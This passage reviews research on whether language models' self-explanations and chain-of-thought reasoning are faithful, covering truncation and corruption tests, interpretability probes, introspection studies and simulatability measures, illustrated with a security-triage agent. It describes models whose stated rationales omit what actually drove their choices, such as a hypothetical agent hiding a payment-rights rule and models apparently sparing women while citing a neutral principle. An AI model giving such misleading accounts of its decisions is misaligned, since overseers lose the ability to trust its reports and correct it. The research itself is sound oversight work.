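Another kind of experiment keeps the task the same and adds something that should not affect it. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, placed four models in an agent loop with the impossible task of submitting data to a validator that rejected each attempt for a different reason. With each tool call, the model had to rate the "aversiveness" of its current state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

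The agents also had a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After an agent used it, the next rating was on average 1.17 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.39), although the task was still impossible. In a comparison condition, the agents had a plainly described tool that reported the system's status.

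| Model | Change after the "reset" tool | Change after the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The comparison matters because agents chose when to use the tools. If they tended to use them when their ratings were unusually high, the next rating would probably have been lower anyway. The larger drop after the "reset" tool suggests that its wording also had an effect. Szeider then separated the tool's description from the message it returned. The description produced an average drop of 1.29 points even when the tool returned a neutral message.

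Szeider also told the agents to base their ratings only on the task and to treat words such as "baseline" as cosmetic. Ratings from Gemini and Grok still fell after the reset. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable result.

The falling ratings might be false, or they might accurately reflect a change that the description caused inside the model. Szeider compares the second possibility to a placebo, which can reduce a patient's pain without treating the illness. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

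These ratings are reports of a state, not reasons for a decision, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would misstate why it escalated an alert. The experiment is more relevant to the confidence score that many agents attach to their verdicts. A team could test that score by adding a tool that returns "calibration complete" and does nothing else. If the score rises, analysts shouldn't use it to decide which alerts to check.

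### Asking for a rationale can change the decision

All these experiments ask the agent to explain itself, and, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, that request can change its decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles. In one condition, the model gave only its choice. In the others, it also gave a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. The researchers compared the choices with those of an ideal player who always takes the higher expected payoff. That player values a 70% chance of $100 at 0.7 × $100 = $70, so would prefer it to a certain $60.

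Most of the conversational models, which had no special training in mathematical reasoning, chose more like the ideal player when asked for a one-sentence explanation. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved their choices away again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception and moved further from the ideal with both kinds of explanation. More than half the reasoning models barely changed. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, presented in different ways, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other decisions.

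Ge and colleagues did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it. Even when the choice comes first, the request for an explanation is already in the prompt and could affect what the model picks.

A security team can check for this effect by running the same alerts with and without the request for reasons and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the team can require reasons in everyday use as well as in testing, so that the agent gets the same prompt in both. Or it can ask for reasons only after the agent has given its verdict. The request then can't affect the verdict, but neither can the reasons the agent writes.

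## Altering the reasoning text and looking inside the model

When an agent writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning may influence the verdict. Researchers can test this by cutting the text short, inserting a mistake or removing a step, then checking whether the verdict changes. If they have access to the model itself, they can also read or alter its internal activity (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and compare that activity with the written reasoning.

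In the alert case, a security team could delete the agent's thought about the hour and let it decide again. If the agent still escalates, it didn't need the written thought, but it may have relied on the sign-in time, which would still be in the record.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

These edits originate with Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and changed its reasoning text in four ways:

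- They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.
- They replaced the text with rows of dots, to see whether extra computation alone would help.
- They had a language model reword the text, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The mistake led it to a wrong answer, so the model was clearly using the text.

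Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Giving the model dots in place of reasoning did not improve its accuracy, and rewording the reasoning barely affected it, so the benefit of reasoning did not seem to come from the extra computation alone or from a code hidden in the phrasing.

Larger models relied less on the reasoning text. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. On addition problems, models also relied on the text less when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues describe this as less faithful reasoning, but a model that can do a sum without writing out the steps may still describe its method accurately. They acknowledge that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful,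 and that they could not independently check how the model reached its answers.

### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, edited the reasoning of 16 models sentence by sentence. Let y be the model's original answer and n the number of sentences. If y_(−i) is the answer without sentence i, and y_(i) is the answer with only sentence i, then

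necessity = (1/n) Σ 1[y_(−i) ≠ y]

sufficiency = (1/n) Σ 1[y_(i) = y]

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the triage agent writes four sentences. If removing one of them changes the verdict, but removing any of the others doesn't, necessity is 0.25. If two of the four would each reproduce the verdict alone, sufficiency is 0.5.

The tasks included solving school mathematics problems and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. The table gives results for seven of the models.

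| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
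| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Most general-purpose models had a necessity below 18% on both tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 74% to 88% on five of the six tasks, but 24% on medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models' reasoning is "decorative" and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes individual steps matter.

The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. In the sufficiency test, the prompt still included the whole film review along with one sentence of reasoning, yet o4-mini gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have matched it about half the time. The program that extracted the answers may often have found none in o4-mini's output and counted that as a change. An early version of the program had already caused a similar error in the study, giving Claude a necessity of 73% on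 news topics, which fell to 3.5% after the researchers corrected it.

Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a model may not need its written steps if the task is easy. For the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 can reread the review and reach the same answer whichever sentence of its reasoning is missing. On invented reviews with one clear cue, necessity was 3% to 18% for three general-purpose models. It rose to between 28% and 35% when the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story".

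Steps can also be redundant. As with facts in the record, deleting one of two sufficient reasons doesn't change the verdict, so two independent routes to an answer are enough to make necessity zero. Basu and Chakraborty's argument that redundancy can't explain the lowest scores reverses an inequality. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes. That bound actually implies at most 1,000 routes.

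Removal tests may even rank unfaithful texts above faithful ones. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared step-removal scores with human labels for 633 reasoning texts written by two small models. A text that people considered faithful scored higher than an unfaithful one in only 35% of pairs. When the answer was right, removing a step changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.23 in faithful texts and 0.41 in unfaithful ones. This is probably because a model that has solved a problem can solve it again when a step is missing, while a model that was justifying an answer it couldn't derive depends on the written justification.

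The labels are people's judgements of the text, so they don't show what happened inside the model. But the same reversal appeared in texts where the researchers had changed the answer with hints, so they knew part of the cause.

Asking for better justifications doesn't seem to make the steps matter more. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

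### When further reasoning stops mattering

A model may use the early part of its reasoning and then continue writing after its answer is settled. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where this happens. They cut reasoning texts after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence p_i after i sentences. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence that produces the largest rise:

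i* = arg max (p_i − p_(i−1))

Suppose the triage agent's confidence is 0.50 before it writes anything and 0.55, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.94 after its four sentences. The boundary is at the second sentence, where confidence rises by 0.38. If the third sentence says "But I should consider whether the laptop is trusted", it looks like a check on the verdict but changes confidence by only 0.01.

Every text has a largest rise in confidence, so the size of that rise and what follows it are more informative than its existence. On one mathematics collection, the largest rise for gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, confidence stayed high, although the models often still expressed doubts and rechecked their work.

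Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The table shows how often the model kept its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers left the correct earlier numbers visible to the model when they changed the later ones, but removed the later text when they changed the earlier ones. The later text also had some influence, since changing half its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

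The study covered only problems the model got wrong without reasoning, and it measured the answer the model gave when forced to stop. The model might have reconsidered if allowed to continue. Later text could also serve other purposes, such as adjusting the model's confidence. For an agent, a late doubt may lead to a tool call that returns new evidence and changes the verdict. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents, and they note that agent tasks may not have a single boundary.

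### Whether the text shows which steps the model used

A verdict can depend on earlier steps other than the ones the text presents as its support. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure the difference. They map which earlier steps logically support each later one, then compare the model's probabilities when it can see all the earlier steps and when it can see only the supporting ones. For the final answer y to question q, the calculation is

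unfaithful part = log [p(y | q, all steps) / p(y | q, supporting steps)]

faithful part = log [p(y | q, supporting steps) / p(y | q)]

Suppose the triage agent mentions the account's payment rights early in its reasoning, but its conclusion rests only on the sign-ins. The probability of escalation is 0.40 with no reasoning, 0.50 with only the steps about the sign-ins and 0.90 with all the steps. The faithful part of the reasoning's effect on the verdict is log₂(0.50/0.40) = 0.32, and the unfaithful part is log₂(0.90/0.50) = 0.85. About 72% of the effect therefore comes from steps that the conclusion doesn't rest on.

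Liu and colleagues found that, on mathematics and questions that require several facts, answers with a larger unfaithful share were consistently less certain, but the link with correctness was weak or inconsistent. Checking whether an agent's verdicts are right is therefore a poor way to find these hidden dependencies. Liu and colleagues' method misses any influence that never appears in the reasoning text, such as payment rights that the agent reads in the record but doesn't mention.

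### Comparing the text with internal activity

Researchers can examine the model's internal activity to look for influences that the text omits. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of an explanation that doesn't match the model's computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path in the model estimated the sum while another calculated the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

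The researchers also looked at problems where Claude wrote out its working. When it was asked for the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Failing to find a step is weaker evidence than finding one, because their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

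Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept they find in its internal activity by altering that activity. When Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activity included the concept of Texas. The researchers replaced this with the concept of California, and Claude's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to automate the comparison. Their system, VERITAS, turns internal activity into words and uses them to classify reasoning texts:

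1. A tool called the Jacobian lens estimates which words the activity at each layer (stage of processing) makes the model more likely to produce later.
2. The researchers take pairs of texts about the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and calculate the average difference in activity. They do this for each layer and each fifth of the text.
3. The lens translates these differences into words called anchors. In one dataset, the anchors associated with faithful texts included "provided", "statement" and "assess".
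4. For a new text, VERITAS measures how strongly the activity matches each anchor, where it does so, and how the match changes.
5. A logistic regression uses these measurements to classify the text as faithful or unfaithful.

Across five datasets, VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 using Qwen3 4B and 0.737 using Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is chance. The best alternatives for those models reached 0.655 and 0.644. Accuracy ranged from 0.62 on biomedical questions to 0.88 on a set of hint experiments. If one in ten rationales were unfaithful, a detector that correctly classified 75% of the faithful rationales and 75% of the unfaithful ones would give three false warnings for every true one.

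VERITAS also mostly examines a different model from the one that wrote the reasoning. It records the activity inside Qwen or Llama as that model reads the question and the finished reasoning. VERITAS may therefore detect features of the text, such as whether it mentions a hint, without identifying what led the original model to its answer.

A detector could also do fairly well on four of the datasets just by recognising wrong answers. These datasets come from the benchmark that Angdembay and colleagues studied, where 69% of the unfaithful texts had wrong answers and knowing only which answers were wrong gave an AUC of 0.696. The judge models that VERITAS outperformed were small, and it may have little advantage over a better one. In Angdembay and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini reached an AUC of 0.782 by reading the text alone, while VERITAS with Qwen3 scored between 0.67 and 0.84 on the benchmark's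 four parts.

### Asking models about their internal states

Researchers would need such tools less if models could report their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers add the activity pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices anything. Models sometimes name the concept. Under the paper's definition, this counts as introspection only if the report is accurate and the model hasn't inferred it from its own earlier output. The model must also recognise the state before describing it, because a pattern for "love" could make it more likely to write that word without any such recognition.

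*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) varied the position of the added pattern while keeping the visible text the same. The results support a causal link between the altered activity and the model's report. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical about the related finding that models can learn to describe their own activity better than other models can describe it. It attributes this advantage to the architecture, since a model already computes with its own representations, which another model would have to translate.

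A model's internal state can also affect its behaviour without the model reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable where the model formed its answer. They could train the model to name the state without error. But none of the ways they asked about it produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

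A model that notices an artificially added concept may still be unable to identify which of five facts decided an alert. Added concepts are useful for research because the experimenter knows what they are, but the causes of an ordinary verdict are probably more numerous and harder to separate.

### Does the reasoning happen in the text?

The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should assume by default that reasoning is mainly internal and that the text is only a partial trace of it. It cites evidence that the text often leaves out influences on the model's answer, that internal activity can reveal an answer before the model writes it, and that altering this activity can improve reasoning without written steps.

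The strongest reply is that on tasks too hard to do without writing, the text is part of the computation. A model can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before it produces the next token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it as input for further steps. The large effect of reasoning on algebra in Lanham and colleagues' experiments fits this account, as does the damage from changing numbers before the commitment boundary.

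Wang accepts the reply for tasks a model can't do without an explicit plan, program or search step. Wang also considers a third possibility, that reasoning helps because it gives the model more computation, whatever the text contains. Lanham and colleagues' model gained nothing from rows of dots, but Wang cites a 2024 experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which meaningless tokens preserved much of the benefit of reasoning on some tasks.

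Wang's own experiments compared the three explanations using the same amount of computation for each. One group of methods altered internal states, another changed the written reasoning, and a third added computation.

| Task | Most accurate approach | Lead over the next best, in points |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Altering internal states | 1.9 |
| Questions requiring a written search plan | Changing the text | 2.3 |
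| Harder mathematics | Adding computation | 3.4 |
| Programming | No clear winner | 0.6 |

On school mathematics, models did 4.9 points better when the researchers corrupted the text but preserved the relevant internal state than when they did the reverse. On the questions with a search plan, preserving the text was better by 1.9 points. These results suggest that whether the text or the internal state matters more depends on the task. They are weaker evidence about how models normally reason, because a model may not normally use the method that improves its performance most.

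Both positions can be true of a single decision, because a model can do part of a calculation in its text and still leave out something that influenced the answer. The triage agent has to write a tool call to get the mailbox record, so its investigation depends on what it writes, but it may be able to weigh five short facts without writing anything. Its text is therefore probably a better guide to how it investigated than to why it escalated.

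### Closed models and long runs

A team that uses a commercial agent can't use many of these methods. To edit the reasoning text, the team needs the full text, not just a summary from the provider, and a way to make the model continue from the altered version. The team could put an edited text into a new prompt, but the model might treat it as someone else's argument and reason again in text the team can't see. Reading the model's internal activity requires access to its weights, which usually only the developer has if the model is closed.

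Long runs require many more reruns to test. Removing sentences one at a time from a run of 40 steps with ten sentences each means 400 edits, and repeating each edit 20 times means 8,000 reruns. After an edit, the agent may call a different tool and get different evidence, so the team can no longer compare the later steps directly. A deleted thought may also remain in a later note. Tracing internal activity was even slower in 2025, when Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words.

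Internal readings also need validation, because information can be present in a model's activity without affecting its answer. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple classifiers on internal activity to detect unfaithful reasoning. The classifiers worked on wrong answers in Llama and on right answers in Qwen, and the researchers found no common signal that covered both. Some classifiers were trained on texts in which models had answered first and justified the answer afterward, as instructed. These did not transfer to the human-labelled texts, but classifiers trained on answers that hints had changed did in some settings.

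A security team with access to the model could test a method for reading its internal activity by training a copy of the agent to escalate every alert about an account with payment rights. The method should identify payment rights as the cause. Suppressing the corresponding activity should stop the unnecessary escalations, while suppressing a random pattern of the same size should not. Passing this test would show that the method can find a planted cause, but causes that develop during ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model and harder to detect.

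## Testing whether a rationale helps predict what the model does next

A team that can't edit an agent's reasoning or look inside its model can still use the rationale to predict what the agent will do. If the triage agent says it escalated the alert because of the two sign-ins, a reader should expect it to close a copy of the alert in which both sign-ins came from home. The team then runs the agent on that copy and checks the prediction. This is a test of simulatability, and it requires only the agent's rationales and verdicts.

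### Origins of the test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, credit the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who described two tasks in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an altered input.

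Hase and Bansal added several controls. They tested people on different cases from the ones explained, because an explanation can reveal the answer to its own case. They measured accuracy before and after people saw the explanations. They also balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong, since otherwise a person could predict an accurate model's answers just by solving the task.

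One study tested whether five ways of explaining small classifiers helped 32 undergraduates predict the classifiers' outputs. Two of the 20 comparisons stood out. LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex one, raised the students' accuracy on census records by 11 percentage points. A method that compared each case with a typical example raised their accuracy on altered inputs by almost 10 points. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of 20 comparisons could pass by chance. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

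*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations in ordinary language. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

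The researchers had language models write related questions, and asked people which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Let C* be the questions for which it implied one, h(x′) the answer a reader inferred for question x′, and o(x′) the model's actual answer. Then

precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)].

Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. So training a model to write explanations that people like may not make it more predictable.

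Chen and colleagues also measured generality, the variety of questions an explanation covers. If the triage agent wrote "I escalate alerts about this laptop at 3 a.m.", it might always do so, but an analyst would learn little about how it handles other alerts.

### How much the rationale adds

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would have done with no explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, uses a measure that includes this baseline, called Normalized Simulatability Gain:

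NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose a reader sees the agent's verdict on one alert and predicts its verdicts on 100 changed copies of that alert. The reader gets 70 right without the rationale and 79 right with it. NSG is then 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the rationale provided 30% of the possible improvement. This is a net figure, because the rationale might have corrected 14 wrong predictions and led the reader to change five right ones to wrong. NSG is negative if the rationale leads to more new errors than corrections.

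Dividing by the room for improvement makes different tasks easier to compare, but the result is unstable when the baseline is high. For example, a net gain of only two correct predictions, from 95 to 97 out of 100, gives an NSG of 0.40.

### The Mayne and Kang study

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the newest from late 2025. Each model gave a binary answer and an explanation for cases from seven datasets. Six were tables of real or realistic records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing and staff turnover, and the seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, predicted each model's answer to the second case in a pair, with and without its explanation of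 the first.

For the six tables, the second case was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The researchers first grouped numbers such as age into bands and required a mix of true outcomes among the neighbouring records. They used existing records because artificial edits can produce impossible cases. One earlier method, applied to the cancer data, produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. The driving dilemmas had no table of features, so the researchers generated pairs of dilemmas with the same kinds of people in different numbers.

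Explanations helped predict what the model did next for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in prediction accuracy. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
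| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

NSG rose with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. It varied more between topics, from an average of 6.0% on the driving dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, which means its explanations made the readers' predictions worse.

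The benefit also depended on the reader, and was larger for the weaker one. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of about 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of about 23%.

Part of the gain came from correcting the readers' tendency to expect too many changes. When a model's answer had stayed the same, the reader gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit of explanations, but an explanation that only argued firmly for the first answer might also persuade a reader to expect the same answer again, without revealing how the model decides.

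### Explanations that mislead every reader

All five readers incorrectly predicted the model's answer for 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 6% to 9% for the proprietary ones. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. Their definition doesn't require that any reader would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

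In one example, researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If the car continues, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

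A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly. Both models spared the women each time, which suggests that gender affected the choice, though each model answered each version only once. Randomness probably doesn't explain most of the study's wrong predictions. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the best NSG anyone could achieve given how much the models' answers varied. The limits were 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but both models scored about 35%.

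In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned over $50,000, citing mainly her occupation. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, although its first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Since both features changed, the pair doesn't show which of them mattered. Across the income data, however, changes in race, sex or age didn't make misleading explanations more common, while changes in education or occupation did. The researchers think models mostly struggle to explain how they use the features most relevant to the task.

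### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible discussion of the case might help a reader predict what the model does next, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
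|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to privileged self-knowledge, which is information a model has about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks. The Gemma models had no separate reasoning text to reread, so rereading can't explain their advantage.

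An example from the staff data illustrates the difference. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new, low-paid employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Claude stressed her low pay and junior post given her age and degree. In the second case, the employee had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude again predicted that she would leave. All five readers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

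Cases like this were the exception. On average, another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the readers was not specific to the model they were predicting.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with three small models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama 3 8B's reasoning text raised a reader's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other two models' answers. Explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points. However, reasoning text can give away the answer to the second question. In one of their examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning text already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention such an office.

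All these readers were language models. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, which was only moderately well. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth also used human readers and treated simulatability as a measure of an explanation's usefulness.

### From "helps predict" to "faithful"

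Mayne and colleagues assume that faithful explanations help an observer predict the model. Even if they do, an explanation might help without being faithful.

The triage agent described earlier escalates every alert about an account with payment rights but cites only foreign sign-ins. Attackers often target accounts that can approve payments, so payment rights and foreign sign-ins tend to occur together. In 90 of 100 related alerts, either both are present or neither is. A reader who trusts the rationale will predict the agent's decision correctly in all 90. If the reader would have got 70 right without it, NSG is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, higher than for any model in the study. The score is this high even though the rationale omits payment rights, which decide every case. The reader's ten errors include foreign sign-ins to accounts without payment rights, where the agent closes the alert.

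Real records make this problem more likely because they preserve the usual links between facts. An artificial copy that changed only the payment rights would expose the rule at once. Limiting the differences to two features helps, but a team would do well to use both real records and artificial copies.

Conversely, a faithful explanation can score badly because the reader can't use it. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights would be a perfectly faithful account of its behaviour but useless to a person trying to predict it.

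A reader can also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as readers and had them predict the output of text classifiers, on samples where the classifier was wrong half the time. A reader that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. Readers given only a description of the task and the names of the categories scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

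The researchers then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0", to make readers depend on the explanations. The best-scoring explanation simply revealed the hidden name, for example that Class_0 meant "surgeon", without describing how the classifier recognised surgeons. Poché and colleagues used readers with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning text, while Mayne and colleagues' larger readers did benefit from explanations. But any team that uses this test should check whether an explanation that only reveals the answer would score just as well.

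### Prediction, rationale and explanation

The position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) offers a stricter standard for language models that explain human decisions, such as why a person turned down a gamble. It treats a model's faithfulness to its own computation as a separate question, but its argument can also be applied to models that explain their own decisions.

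Wang separates three claims that researchers often run together:

- **Decision prediction:** the model anticipates what people choose. Accuracy on new cases supports this.
- **Rationale generation:** the model gives a coherent and plausible account of the choice. Readers' judgements support this.
- **Decision explanation:** the account captures what produced or shaped the choice. This needs evidence that a system which only predicts and narrates could not also provide.

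A model could learn from psychology papers both to predict that someone will refuse a gamble and to say that people dislike losses. To show that dislike of losses explains the refusal, researchers would have to define it precisely, then test cases that separate it from a general dislike of risk. Wang would also have them compare the account with weaker rivals, such as a narrator that sees the choice and makes up a reason, and limit the conclusion to the kinds of decision they tested.

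Some researchers would reply that no one can ask more of an explanation than accurate prediction and a plausible reason. Wang accepts that both are valuable but objects to calling them an explanation. The distinction matters for the triage agent because a team that wants to correct the agent's rule on payment rights has to know that the rule exists.

The comparison with other models' explanations partly meets Wang's demand, because it rules out the possibility that any competent account of the same answer would work equally well. But those other models were explaining their own answers, not the tested model's. A stricter comparison would be with an observer who studies a hundred of the tested model's past verdicts and then describes its habits. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information an observer couldn't derive from a model's inputs and outputs, but they didn't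 make this kind of comparison.

Another useful comparison is with explanations from the same model in a fresh conversation, where it is given the case and the answer as someone else's work and asked to justify the answer. GPT-5.2 may generally treat new employees as likely to leave. It would then mention time at the company whenever it discussed such a case, and also rely on it in the next decision. Its explanation would help a reader predict that decision without drawing on any record of how the model reached the first answer. If explanations from the fresh conversation helped just as much, the advantage would come from the model's stable habits of judgement rather than from access to a particular decision.

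### Judging rationales by their usefulness

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing faithfulness tests suit explanations that a language model writes about itself. They trace many of these tests to three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and argue that none of them holds for language models:

- **Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.** But one language model can give different answers and explanations on two runs of the same prompt.
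- **A model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions.** But a missing comma can change a language model's answer, so inputs that look the same to people may not be similar for the model.
- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.** But a model may draw on what it learned in training, and still judge a review to be positive or negative after every emotional word has gone.

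These objections apply less to Mayne and colleagues' study than to tests that delete words. The researchers used mostly real records and measured randomness in two models. They also tried three versions of the prompt on Qwen3-32B, and NSG stayed between 26% and 30%. Wording could still affect the results for other models.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether explanations are actionable, meaning they help people make better decisions. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers would compare the accuracy, speed, workload and harmful mistakes of doctors with and without these arguments. When agents act alone, explanations could also help developers find faults, but Herrewijnen and colleagues don't consider them enough on their own when the stakes are high.

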